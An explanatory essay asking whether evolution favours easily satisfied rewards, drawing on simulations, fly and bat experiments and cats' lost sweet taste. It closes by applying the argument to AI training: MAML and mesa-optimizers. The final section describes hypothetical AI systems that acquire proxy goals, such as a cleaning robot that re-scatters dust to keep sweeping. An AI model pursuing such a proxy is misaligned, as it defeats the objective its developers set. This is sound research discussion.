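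Ackley and Littman also described shielding, the reverse of the hiding effect. A good innate action network makes up for the poor goals in a harmful evaluation network, so selection can't distinguish the genes for those goals from genes for better ones.

Neither finding suggests that evolution favours rewards that are easy to satisfy. When selection on a gene relaxes, the gene drifts. Each connection in the evaluation network can have one of sixteen strengths, and if mutation flips every bit equally often, without selection all sixteen should become about equally common in the long run. Some of the resulting rewards would be easy to obtain and others almost impossible.

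Drift could still make rewards easier to satisfy if random mutations tended to make them less specific. A liking for ripe berries might require precise wiring, and damage to that wiring might leave a liking for anything red. But damage could just as well leave an animal that likes nothing, and we can't tell from Ackley and Littman's results which is more common.

### Why a bad reward still matters while learning continues

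An animal born with the right behaviour keeps learning. If it dislikes food, it may learn to avoid the food it was born approaching. A bad reward can therefore be free from selection only if it has little effect on what the animal does.

To put numbers on this, suppose that an animal's fitness is proportional to the share of its chances to eat that it takes. It is born taking a share $x_0$, and its reward gradually teaches it to take a share $g$ instead. If it learns at a rate $L$, as Papaj's insects do, its average over a life of length $T$ is

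$$\bar{x} = g + (x_0 - g)\,\frac{1 - e^{-LT}}{LT}$$

A useful reward teaches the animal to take every chance, so $g = 1$. A reward that makes it avoid food has $g = 0$. An inert reward teaches it nothing about food, so $g = x_0$. With a learning rate of 0.06 and a life of 100 trials, the averages are:

| Share taken at birth | Useful reward | Inert reward | Reward for avoiding food |
|---|---|---|---|
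| 20% | 87% | 20% | 3% |
| 80% | 97% | 80% | 13% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 16% |

When the behaviour is mostly learned, an animal with the useful reward eats more than four times as much as one with the inert reward. When the behaviour is 99% innate, the useful reward increases the amount eaten by less than 1%. This is the relaxed selection that Ackley and Littman's gene patterns suggest. But even at 99% innate, an animal with the reward for avoiding food misses about five-sixths of its meals, so selection against that reward remains very strong.

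Selection can still hinder the spread of even the inert reward. As a rough rule, drift outweighs selection when a gene's disadvantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. In a population of 1,000, that means a disadvantage below 0.1%, and the behaviour would have to be about 99.9% innate before losing the useful reward did so little harm. In a population of 100, about 99% would be enough.

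The same reasoning applies to an easy but worthless reward. A squirrel that is born opening nuts but also enjoys gnawing pebbles will soon discover pebbles and neglect its nuts. If it instead had a useless taste for a mineral it never encountered, it would lose nothing. So as long as animals keep learning from reward, selection is less likely to remove a worthless reward that is hard to obtain. Relaxed selection lets useless tastes accumulate, but selection should still remove the easily satisfied ones first.

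### How innate behaviour could resist a bad reward

Shielding works only if something stops learning from undoing the innate behaviour. Learning may be too slow to undo much of it in an animal's lifetime. If the learning rate in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.06, the reward for avoiding food would make an animal with 99% innate behaviour lose only about 5% of its meals.

Another possibility is that learning barely affects behaviour that is already almost certain. Under the learning rule that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give, punishing an action lowers the agent's preference for it in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent takes the action. A punishment therefore lowers the preference for an action taken 99% of the time by only a fiftieth as much as for one taken half the time. Rehearsal makes up some of the difference, because the agent repeats the punishment up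 to 20 times or until it produces a different action. But a strong enough instinct could still persist through a short life in which the agent is wrongly punished for following it.

Learning towards the wrong goal may even help a little at first. Yael Niv's 1998 lecture, *Learning and Evolution: The Baldwin Effect*, describes a dispute about networks that Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi selected for finding food. During life, the networks practised a different task, predicting the results of their own actions, and this practice improved their foraging. Nolfi and his colleagues concluded that evolution had selected networks for which progress on one task brought progress on the other.

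Inman Harvey disagreed. In each generation the best 20 of 100 networks had five offspring each, so the population soon consisted of one successful type and its slightly damaged mutants. He pointed out that moving a mutant's connections towards almost any distant target will usually bring them a little closer to the successful type on the way. Practice at an unrelated task could therefore repair some of the damage.

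The repair can be very small. Suppose the target is ten times as far from the successful type as the mutant is, and at right angles to the mutation. As it learns, the mutant gets only 0.5% closer to the successful type before it begins to move away, and if it learns the new task completely, it ends up ten times as far away as it started. So this benefit can't protect a bad reward from selection for long if the animal keeps learning.

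### Does learning fade away?

If learning disappeared once the behaviour was innate, a bad reward could do no harm. Watson and Wiles (2002), in *The rise and fall of learning*, tested part of this by letting the learning rate evolve. Their simulated agents had to eat one kind of food, which always looked the same, and avoid a toxin whose appearance kept changing. Each agent inherited its starting connections and a learning rate.

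The average learning rate rose steeply at first, as selection favoured agents that could learn to recognise the food. After about 100 generations nearly every agent could do so, and the learning rate fell sharply while the innate response to food improved. The main drawback of learning was that a high learning rate made agents overcorrect, so agents that were born with nearly the right response and adjusted it slightly did better than agents that relied on large adjustments.

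Innate behaviour got worse while the learning rate rose, with newborns' response to food falling below what random connections would produce. Watson and Wiles suggest that fast learners benefit from weak starting connections, which they can adjust more finely. A population may therefore be especially dependent on its teaching signal just before the behaviour becomes innate.

Learning never disappeared, and its rate settled between 0.025 and 0.15. Watson and Wiles attribute this to mutation and the constantly changing toxin. They also cite an earlier simulation by French and Messinger in which learning carried no penalty. In that simulation, the behaviour stopped becoming more innate once the agents could learn it, so they would still have needed a teaching signal.

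In Watson and Wiles's simulation, the researchers told each agent the correct response, so the signal couldn't evolve. But their result makes it seem less likely that the signal would be completely shielded from selection. If some learning remains, there is still some selection against a signal that teaches the wrong thing.

### Learning without reward

A population can also stop learning from reward but keep learning without it, much as rats can learn their way around a maze before they have found any food in it. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that went through this change.

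An agent had to reach a target on a flat surface in ten steps. It saw where the target was, but its view was rotated by a random angle in each life, so it had to learn which movement led in which direction. Its only reward came at the end of each trial and depended on how close it had got to the target. Each agent lived 64 lives of 50 trials each.

The agents could learn through ordinary reinforcement learning and through neuromodulation, in which activity in one part of the network changes connections elsewhere in it. Neuromodulation had no access to the reward, but it could use what the agent saw after each movement.

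Arnold and colleagues ran the simulation five times, for 1,500 generations each, with similar results. In the run they analysed most closely, reinforcement learning appeared by generation 3. Neuromodulation began to help two generations later, and from about generation 10 it could produce some learning without any reward. After about generation 100, neuromodulation produced nearly all the learning, and by the end reinforcement learning had stopped. The part of the network that estimated future reward was still there but had no function.

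The change cut the number of trials needed to do well from more than 3,000, for reinforcement learning from scratch, to about ten for the final agents. At first, the agents tried movements at random. Later, they all began by moving in a similar direction, watched how the view changed, and turned towards the target.

But evolution didn't find this method without reward. When the researchers left out reinforcement learning, the agents had learned almost nothing after 1,500 generations. Reward seems to have served as scaffolding by getting agents to learn something useful, so that evolution could then find a faster way for them to learn it.

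In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, half of the mutations to an agent's ordinary connections moved them towards the values its parent had learned, and many mutations to its neuromodulation copied the effects of the parent's learning. This is partly Lamarckian, and the researchers acknowledge that it is biologically implausible. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can make reward unnecessary, but not that the Baldwin effect would do so by itself.

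The reward function was also fixed. If it had been able to evolve, selection would have stopped acting on it by the end, because a reward that no longer changes any connection can't affect fitness. It could have drifted into a reward for standing still, and the agents would still have reached their targets. This is the clearest case for relaxed selection on rewards, and it requires only that learning from reward stops, even if other learning continues.

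### When the environment changes

A reward that has become useless may be needed again. Suppose squirrels are born knowing how to open a nut, and over many generations some of them lose their taste for the kernel. Then another species of tree replaces the original one, and its nuts open differently. The squirrels that still like the taste can learn a new method, but the others have only the old instinct and no reward to help them learn a new one.

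How many squirrels can still learn depends on how long selection was relaxed. If one birth in a thousand introduces a mutation that destroys the taste, and selection doesn't remove these mutations, about 37% of squirrels should still have the taste after 1,000 generations. After 5,000 generations only 0.7% should, or about seven in a population of 1,000, although by chance there could be many more or none.

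Even seven might be enough. If the old instinct lets a squirrel take 20% of its chances to eat the new nuts, then by the earlier table a squirrel that can learn gets more than four times as much food as one that can't. If it also leaves four times as many offspring, squirrels with the taste would make up about 70% of the population within four or five generations. But the population has to survive until then with most squirrels close to starving, and if no squirrel has kept the taste, the population also has to wait for a mutation to restore it.

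Northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials from Australia, show how quickly an unused defence can disappear. Olena reports in *After Relocation, an Endangered Species Stops Avoiding Predator Scents* that conservationists moved some to an island without predators, and 13 generations later their descendants no longer avoided predators' smells. This could endanger them if they return to the mainland. The comparison is imperfect because the quolls lost a response, not necessarily a reward. Thirteen generations also seem too few for new mutations to accumulate by drift, so selection against needless caution may be a better explanation.

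An improvement in the environment can be dangerous too. In the example with slow learning, a reward for avoiding food made an animal miss only 5% of its meals because it died before it had learned much. If its predators disappeared and it lived ten times as long, the same reward would make it miss 37%, because it would have time to unlearn an instinct that was still as good as ever at birth.

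## What do animals show about learning and evolved preferences?

Researchers can read a simulated agent's reward function from its genes, but in an animal they can only observe choices, which may come from inherited starting behaviour, learning or both. A fly that lays its eggs on pineapple may find the smell rewarding, or it may be born with a tendency to lay there. Biologists have evolved insects under conditions close to those of the Baldwin effect, but they have measured preferences and learning, not rewards.

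### Flies that chose between orange and pineapple

The closest experiment is in Mery and Kawecki (2004), *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*. In every generation, 150 adult fruit flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. The researchers always bred the next generation from eggs on the orange dish for some populations, and always from eggs on the pineapple dish for others. They almost always used eggs that the flies laid in the last three hours.

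Half of these populations also had a chance to learn. For the first three hours, the wrong dish contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies and kills their larvae. Fresh dishes without quinine then replaced the first ones. A fly could then choose the right dish either because it was born preferring it or because it remembered which flavour had been bitter. All the larvae grew up on the same cornmeal, so they couldn't acquire a preference from their food.

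Selection ran for 47 generations, with a few interruptions. After 23 and 46 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the flies' innate preferences by leaving out the quinine.

| Eggs kept | Quinine in the first three hours | Innate preference that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | None | Clearly stronger for orange |
| Orange | In the pineapple dish | Stronger for orange, but less so |
| Pineapple | None | Hardly changed |
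| Pineapple | In the orange dish | Shifted towards pineapple |

Learning slowed the evolution of an innate preference for orange and sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and the other 42% on pineapple. After 46 generations of selection for pineapple, the surviving populations selected without learning still laid 41–43% of their eggs on it. Those selected with learning laid 45–52% on it, even when there was no quinine to learn from.

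Mery and Kawecki suggest that whether learning strengthens or weakens selection for an innate preference depends on which flies learn the most. Take two flies that innately lay 40% and 50% of their eggs on pineapple. Without learning, the second leaves 25% more offspring. If learning raises the two figures to 50% and 55%, its advantage shrinks to 10%, but if learning raises them to 45% and 65%, its advantage grows to 44%. The gain function that Kawecki later helped to develop is based on the same reasoning. The pineapple populations that learned best tended to have the strongest innate preference, as the second case would predict, but there were only eight pineapple populations and the correlation narrowly missed significance.

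The speed-up is harder to explain than the slowdown. In the last three hours of the tests, flies from the pineapple populations showed no sign of remembering that orange had been bitter, although every generation had needed to learn this. Perhaps they had learned it better earlier in the experiment, or the effect was too small to detect. Mery and Kawecki also consider a social explanation. Fruit flies like to lay where others have laid, so a fly with a rare preference for pineapple might follow the others to orange unless they had learned to avoid it. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 killed off 14 of the 39 remaining populations, leaving only four of each pineapple type for the final comparison.

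Flies in both groups that could learn had become better learners by generation 46, although the correct response never changed for them. Papaj's model had predicted this, because learning remains useful in a constant environment as long as the innate response is far from ideal.

It isn't clear what made them better learners. Heyes and colleagues discuss a related experiment in which selected flies learned faster about orange and pineapple, and also about tomato and apple, which were new to them. The flies might have evolved a better way of linking flavours with quinine, or they might have tasted quinine more strongly. A stronger taste would be a change in the reward function, because the same mouthful would be a bigger punishment. But it would make the flies more sensitive to something that kills their young, which is the opposite of an evolved preference for an empty reward.

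### Which lessons flies learn most readily

In 2014 Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens reported an experiment in which flies could learn from either of two cues. Carter (2016), in *“Prepared learning” in bats*, describes four artificial worlds in which egg-laying sites differed in colour and smell. In one, colour always indicated which site had contained quinine, and smell was half as reliable. In another, smell was the reliable cue. Both cues were reliable in the third world, and both were unreliable in the fourth.

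After 40 generations, flies from the world with reliable colours readily learned to avoid a colour paired with quinine, but not a smell paired with it. Flies from the world with reliable smells did the reverse. Quinine was the punishment in both worlds, so the difference came from which cue had predicted egg survival. Selection made learning quicker only for the reliable cue. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an inborn taste for a cue was useful only if the cue was reliable in enough places.

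Heyes and colleagues point out that the flies might have evolved to pay more attention to colour in general, rather than to link colour with quinine. They propose an experiment in which colour predicts quinine and flavour predicts a change in temperature. Flies that had evolved specific links would get better at learning those two pairings, while flies that had evolved to pay more attention would learn more about either cue, whatever it predicted.

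Biologists disagree about a similar result in rats. In the 1960s John Garcia and his colleagues reported that rats easily learn to avoid a flavour that precedes illness, but not a light or sound that does. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, a 2025 paper, still presents this as a notable example of learning tuned by evolution. Heyes and colleagues think later experiments have overturned it. They argue that rats do learn to link other cues with illness, but show it by freezing or avoiding a place instead of drinking less.

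Liefting, Hoedjes and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for associative learning of color stimuli reveals correlated evolution*, bred the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* for its ability to learn about colours. The selected wasps also learned better about other cues and with a different reward. Selection probably improved learning itself, because a stronger response to one reward couldn't easily explain these results.

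Carter's examples from bats show that the same reward can be easy or hard for a species to learn to obtain, depending on the cue that leads to it. The flower-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* can learn a feeder's location after a single visit. But when only the shape of an object indicated which of two places held food, these bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time.

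It is difficult to say how the bats' abilities evolved. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) explains that comparisons between living species depend on assumptions about past environments that are often impossible to check. Evolving animals in a laboratory avoids this problem but takes years, and Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic, according to its web page *Experimental evolution of cognition*.

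### Waddington's flies did not learn

Conrad Waddington's experiments on genetic assimilation are often discussed alongside the Baldwin effect. In one, he exposed fly embryos to ether vapour and bred from those that grew enlarged balancing organs, which looked like a second pair of wings. According to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, it took fewer than 30 generations for the trait to develop in flies that had not been exposed to ether. In another experiment, he heated pupae to produce flies that lacked a small wing vein, and this trait also eventually appeared without the heat.

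Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the heat experiment with a different trait, extra wing veins. In a genetically mixed population, the extra veins began to appear without heat after eight generations of selection. Of four inbred populations, one assimilated the trait, one never did, and two died out under the repeated heat. Sabarís and colleagues found that selection had spread gene variants already present in the flies. They could also breed flies with extra veins without using heat, so heat helped but wasn't necessary.

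These experiments show that a trait that first appears in response to the environment can become innate within a few dozen generations if suitable genes are available. They can't show how selection changes an animal's likes and dislikes, because the pupa doesn't learn the trait through reward. Heat disturbs the development of its wings, and the researcher then chooses which adults breed.

### When a good proxy stops working

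Outside the laboratory, animals do pursue things that bring them no benefit. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which gives them no food. An exaggerated imitation that draws a stronger response than the real thing is called a supernormal stimulus. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, which resemble very large, shiny females.

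These beetles' ancestors evolved in a world without bottles. If the largest, brownest, shiniest object around was always a female, a beetle that preferred bigger and browner objects without limit did as well as one that recognised females precisely, so there was no selection for an upper limit. The preference became harmful only when people began throwing bottles away, so it isn't evidence that selection favoured empty rewards.

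Another species can also change the environment. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest makes rapid begging calls that sound like a whole brood, and the warblers feed it as if it were one. Begging calls became a less reliable proxy because cuckoos evolved to exploit them. Many host species have since evolved to throw out eggs that don't look like their own, so selection is working against the mistake.

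These cases concern innate responses, and a gull chick that pecks at a rod may not find the rod rewarding. Artificial sweeteners are better evidence about rewards because animals learn to seek them out. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to run to a calorie-free saccharin solution. Chemists first made saccharin in 1879, about six human generations ago, whereas mammals' taste for sugar is millions of years old. People can now have sweetness without energy, much as contraception lets them have sex without offspring.

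Even if selection had time to respond, it might keep a proxy that had become fairly unreliable. In the earlier invented example, pursuing the good proxy gave an animal a fitness of 720, and pursuing the true goal gave it 400. If a third of the things that satisfied the proxy became worthless imitations that the animal couldn't recognise, its fitness would fall to 480, still above the true goal's 400. Selection would favour the true goal only if more than 44% were imitations.

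Real animals also have more than one reward. When mice can choose between sugar and an artificial sweetener, they like both at first, but within about two days they drink almost only the sugar. Mice genetically engineered so they can't taste sweetness learn the same preference, because sensors in the gut detect the sugar and signal to the brain. Sweetness is therefore a quick proxy, and evolution has kept the slower but more accurate gut signal alongside it.

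Learned preferences can also outlast their usefulness, though usually not for long. Carter retells Björn Siemers's observation of an insect-eating bat that accidentally slid into a round bowl of mealworms. The bat later attacked the round bowl 20 times when it was empty, but attacked a square bowl full of live mealworms only twice. The next night it attacked the empty round bowl three times and lost interest.

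Innate preferences can last much longer. *Choice alters Drosophila oviposition site preference on menthol* reports that fruit flies still avoided laying eggs on menthol after at least 52 generations with nowhere else to lay them. The dislike may have persisted because menthol is somewhat toxic to them. But flies with nowhere else to lay eggs also gain little from losing the dislike, so there may have been almost no selection against it.

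### Cats and the taste of sugar

Over much longer periods, an unused reward can disappear. Cats are indifferent to sugar because they lack a working sweet receptor, as researchers at the Monell Chemical Senses Center found in 2005. Mammals normally build this receptor from two proteins, but in cats the gene for one of them, *Tas1r2*, has lost a stretch of 247 DNA letters and no longer works. Tigers and cheetahs have the same damage.

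The likely explanation is relaxed selection. An animal that eats only meat rarely meets sugar, so a mutation that breaks its sweet receptor does little harm and can spread by drift. In 2012 some of the same researchers found broken versions of the gene in seven other meat-eating mammals, including sea lions and spotted hyenas. The mutations differed between lineages, so the ability to taste sugar had disappeared independently several times.

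This pattern makes diet the most plausible cause, but it doesn't establish the order of events in cats. Their ancestors may have given up plants and then lost the taste, or a chance mutation may have removed the taste and made plants less attractive. It's also unclear whether the broken gene spread purely by drift or brought some small benefit, such as not having to make an unnecessary receptor.

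If so, cats probably lost their sweet taste because selection for it relaxed once their food was no longer sweet. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, selection relaxed because a learned behaviour, approaching food, had become innate. The cats' lost reward also wasn't replaced by one that is easier to satisfy. Cats can't get this reward from sugar or, as far as we know, from anything else.

A useful reward of this kind can sometimes return after its original gene has disappeared, although this may take a very long time. Birds lack the *Tas1r2* gene, but hummingbirds live on nectar and strongly prefer sugary water. Their ancestors evolved a new way to taste sugar through changes to a receptor that detects savoury flavours in other animals.

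### Preferences are not yet rewards

None of these studies followed a reward signal itself through a Baldwin process. Mery and Kawecki tracked where flies laid their eggs, and Dunlap and Stephens tracked which cues flies learned from. The studies of cats compare living species, so they can't show whether learning contributed to the change.

Human sociability may be the nearest candidate for a reward that the Baldwin effect has shaped. Heyes and colleagues argue that the effect acts mainly on perception, attention, movement and motivation, and less on central learning mechanisms. People are more likely than chimpanzees to choose social activities over solitary ones, which probably helps children learn by imitation. But this preference also helps with care and cooperation, and Heyes and colleagues find no evidence that it evolved specifically for imitation. They leave open whether the Baldwin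 effect produced people's motivation to align their thoughts and actions with those of others.

Flies would allow a more direct test. Researchers could repeat the pineapple experiment and, every few generations, check whether untrained flies learn to choose a colour because it leads to the smell of pineapple. If flies from the selected populations learned this and control flies didn't, the smell itself would have become more rewarding. If both groups learned equally well, selection would have changed only where the flies lay their eggs at the start. The researchers could then add a dish that smelled of pineapple but was useless for raising larvae, and see whether the flies' descendants still found the smell rewarding.

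## Does the argument carry over to AI trained by gradient descent on a chosen objective?

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning know what the reward is because they choose it, whereas biologists who breed flies have to guess what the flies find rewarding. The developers either write the reward function themselves or train a second model to score the system's behaviour. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's connection strengths, or weights, to increase the reward.

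This resembles the squirrel's learning, but the pull towards quick proxies in the squirrels came from natural selection, the outer loop. An ordinary training run has almost no equivalent of that loop.

### What ordinary training removes from the argument

Natural selection can replace a slow reward with a quicker one only if some animals inherit the quicker one. Let $r$ be the strength of an inherited liking and $W$ an animal's number of offspring. If offspring inherit the liking exactly, its average strength changes in one generation by

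$$\Delta \bar{r} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, r)}{\bar{W}}$$

This is a simple form of the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory. The covariance at the top measures the extent to which animals with a stronger liking have more offspring. If the liking is equally strong in every animal, the covariance is zero and the liking does not change, however much time the animals waste on learning.

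An ordinary training run has one reward function from start to finish, so selection has no variation to act on. In the earlier invented example, the good proxy gave a fitness of 720 and the true goal gave 400. A developer who had chosen the true goal would get the result worth 400. Slow learning would produce a poor model without replacing the reward with an easier one.

Training also carries learned weights forward, since each step starts from the weights the last step produced. Pope (2023) stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals mostly can't do this across generations. By his rough estimate, a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection then changes the genes slightly, and death erases everything the brain learned except what culture has passed on. Genetic assimilation spares each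 generation from relearning what its parents knew. A network in a single run doesn't lose its earlier lessons in this way, so it has no such relearning for assimilation to remove.

Carrying learning forward also weakens the case for a quick proxy. Suppose the animals in the invented example could pass on everything they had learned. Learning to reach the true goal would then take the lineage 600 steps once, instead of 600 steps in every lifetime. Over three lifetimes of 1,000 steps, the true goal would yield 2,400 and the proxy 2,320.

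A training run can also be very long by an animal's standards. Grimmer estimates in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that an unbroken line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day would hear 730 billion words in 100,000 years. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers now often use trillions. Developers usually start a new model from random weights, so not everything carries over from one model to the next, but a single run can contain as much language as thousands of human generations would hear.

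The outer processes also differ in what they adjust. Natural selection acts on all of an animal's genes together, according to how many offspring the animal leaves. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, this let good innate behaviour shield genes for bad goals from selection. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each of the weights that produce the behaviour. The AI has no separate set of inherited instincts whose faults later learning could hide.

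Even so, gradient descent can remove a fault only if the fault affects the model's performance in training, and one fault can hide the effect of another. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights and should equal 1. Weights of 3 and −2 give zero error, as do weights of 1 and 0, so gradient descent changes neither pair. If a later situation uses only the first weight, the model with weights of 3 and −2 will be badly wrong.

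Finally, developers can see what a reward is doing and change it. An engineer who sees a simulated cyclist riding in circles can rewrite the reward the same day, whereas natural selection can remove a taste for pebbles only after it has harmed some squirrels. Soares expects training to fail at giving advanced AI the goals we want, but even he grants in *A central AI alignment problem* that people can foresee problems and so have a better chance than natural selection did.

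But this advantage depends on what the developers look for. If they keep revising a reward function until the agent's reward rises quickly, they are selecting for rewards that are easy to collect, which natural selection cannot do. And if they automate the search for a reward function, reward functions vary and compete again.

### Why gradients are not the decisive difference

Gradient descent can itself produce something very like the Baldwin effect if it adjusts where learning starts. Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2017, called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML. The network faces many related tasks and begins each one from the same starting weights, $\theta$. On task $i$, it learns by taking a small step that reduces its error $L_i$:

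$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient. The outer loop then looks for the starting weights that give the lowest average error after learning:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_i\,[L_i(\theta'_i)]$$

MAML discards the weights $\theta'_i$ learned on each task, just as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Only the starting weights carry over, and the outer loop improves them according to how well learning went. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) notes the proposed link between MAML and the Baldwin effect, which comes from an experiment that compared the two directly.

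In that experiment, *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) kept gradient descent for learning within each task but replaced MAML's outer gradient with mutation and selection. One task was to fit a wave after seeing ten points on it. The wave's height and position changed every time, so no fixed network could do well. Each network got five learning steps, and selection favoured starting weights that led to a small error after those steps. The evolved networks did about as well as MAML's, although in simple cases MAML needed less data. Before seeing any points, an evolved network produced a wave of roughly the right kind, which it then adjusted to fit.

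Fernando and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah to run. They compared Baldwinian evolution, which reset the network to its inherited weights before each episode, with a Lamarckian version that kept the learned weights and passed them on. In a third version, the networks evolved but didn't learn.

When the target speed rose slightly from one episode to the next, the Lamarckian version did best, because the weights that suited one speed were a good start for the next. When the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes, the Baldwinian version did best and the Lamarckian version did worst, learning to run backwards but never forwards. There were only five runs of this task, but the difference is plausible, because weights specialised for running backwards are a bad starting point for learning to run forwards.

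Both versions used the same kind of learning and the same kind of selection. They differed in what the next episode and the next generation received:

| Method | How the outer loop searches | What the next round starts from |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Gradients | Starting weights, adjusted for how well learning went |
| Baldwinian evolution | Mutation and selection | Starting weights, with mutations |
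| Lamarckian evolution | Mutation and selection | Learned weights, with mutations |
| Ordinary training | No outer loop | Learned weights |

Learning can shape an inherited starting point in the first two methods, whether or not the outer loop uses gradients. Ordinary training is closer to Lamarckian evolution, because each step builds directly on what the network has learned.

Fernando and colleagues also let evolution set the discount factor, which determines how much a delayed reward counts. In the forwards-and-backwards task, it fell to the lowest value they allowed, 0.92, under Baldwinian evolution and rose to the highest, 0.9999, under Lamarckian evolution. At 0.92, a reward twelve steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The Baldwinian learners, which had to start afresh each time, therefore evolved a more short-sighted goal, probably because prompt rewards are easier to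 learn from. This is a pull towards rewards that are quick to learn, but not towards ones that can be earned without doing the task, because the reward still depended on running in the right direction and selection still acted on the total reward over all ten episodes.

Grimmer makes the connection between selection and gradients mathematical. He shows that the path of a simulated lineage is equivalent to noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. A simple case gives the idea. Suppose that a parent with genes $\theta$ has offspring with small random mutations $\delta$, which are equally likely in every direction and have variance $\sigma^2$. If the chance that an offspring continues the lineage is proportional to its fitness $F$, the average mutation among those that do is approximately

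$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla \log F(\theta)$$

Individual mutations go in all directions, but on average the lineage moves uphill, as it would if someone had calculated the gradient.

His other result concerns what the outer loop measures. Suppose that a young animal faces a series of tasks and may die each time it fails one. If $L(\theta_n)$ is the logarithm of its chance of surviving task $n$, then the logarithm of its chance of surviving childhood is

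$$\log F = \sum_n L(\theta_n)$$

The outer loop of MAML++, a later version of MAML, maximises the same sum, whereas the original MAML measures only performance at the end of learning. Grimmer compares the original to a final exam and MAML++ to regular assignments.

An outer loop that counts mistakes during learning favours a good start or quick learning much more strongly than one that tests only the finished learner. Suppose one learner has a 10% chance of dying at each of its first ten tasks and then performs perfectly for the next ten, while another has a 1% chance of dying at each of the twenty tasks. The first would win under a test given only at the end, but it has only a 35% chance of surviving all twenty tasks, compared with 82% for the second.

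Developers mostly release finished models, so a language model's errors during its first week of training use computing time but don't count against it later. Even if reward functions varied between training runs, the pull towards quick rewards would therefore be weak as long as developers could afford to keep training and compared only the final models. The pull would be strong if they stopped each run early, because a short run limits how much the model can learn, just as a short life does for an animal.

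### Proxy goals inside a trained model

A fixed reward function doesn't guarantee that the trained model will pursue what the reward measures. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training might produce a model that contains a goal of its own, searches through possible plans and picks the one that best serves that goal. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its goal the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one the developers chose. If the model plans perfectly, the two are related as follows:

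$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$. Training scores this behaviour by the base objective, while the model selects it using its own objective. As in the definition of an optimal reward function, the outer process scores a goal only by the behaviour it leads to.

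For example, suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things will behave identically in these mazes. If the developers then put the agents in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, only the first will go to the door.

Many goals may fit the training data equally well, and most of them won't be the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour a proxy over the intended goal. One is that a proxy can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. Similarly, training may build in a goal that has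 reliably coincided with high reward, leaving the model more computing time to plan how to achieve it.

A proxy may also be shorter to describe than the real objective. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a brain that valued its genes would have needed an inborn description of them, while a brain that valued food could use information from its senses. Because gradient descent improves a model in small steps, it may tend to build simple parts first. A model that can already predict how its actions affect a proxy needs extra machinery to predict how the proxy affects the real objective, and this machinery may not help until it is complete.

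These arguments predict goals that are simple or quick to pursue, but not goals that a model could satisfy in training without doing anything useful. A model with such a goal would score badly, and gradient descent would change it. But a goal that takes useful work to satisfy in training can later be satisfied without it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds that it can scatter the dust again, it can keep sweeping the same floor forever.

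None of this requires a Baldwin effect, since the goal forms within one training run rather than over generations. Models that learn while they are working offer a closer parallel. A language model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a conversation, but it normally loses the rule when the conversation ends because its weights haven't changed. If further training rewards the model for how well it does in many such conversations, the weights correspond to inherited genes and each conversation to a lifetime. It then becomes useful for the weights to encode anything the model would otherwise have to work out repeatedly.

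If the model repeatedly has to work out which things lead to reward, training could turn one of those things into a built-in goal. This is an inference, and no one has shown it experimentally. This process would favour proxies that are reliable and take a long time to discover, as in the example of birds and rustling leaves. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a built-in proxy needs a fairly stable relationship to the real objective.

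### How strong is the case for proxy goals?

Hubinger and colleagues support their argument with reasoning and invented examples, and they say that nobody has a complete theory of when such goals arise. A given model may not even have a goal. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, without pursuing anything itself. A model might likewise have many useful habits without an internal goal tying them together.

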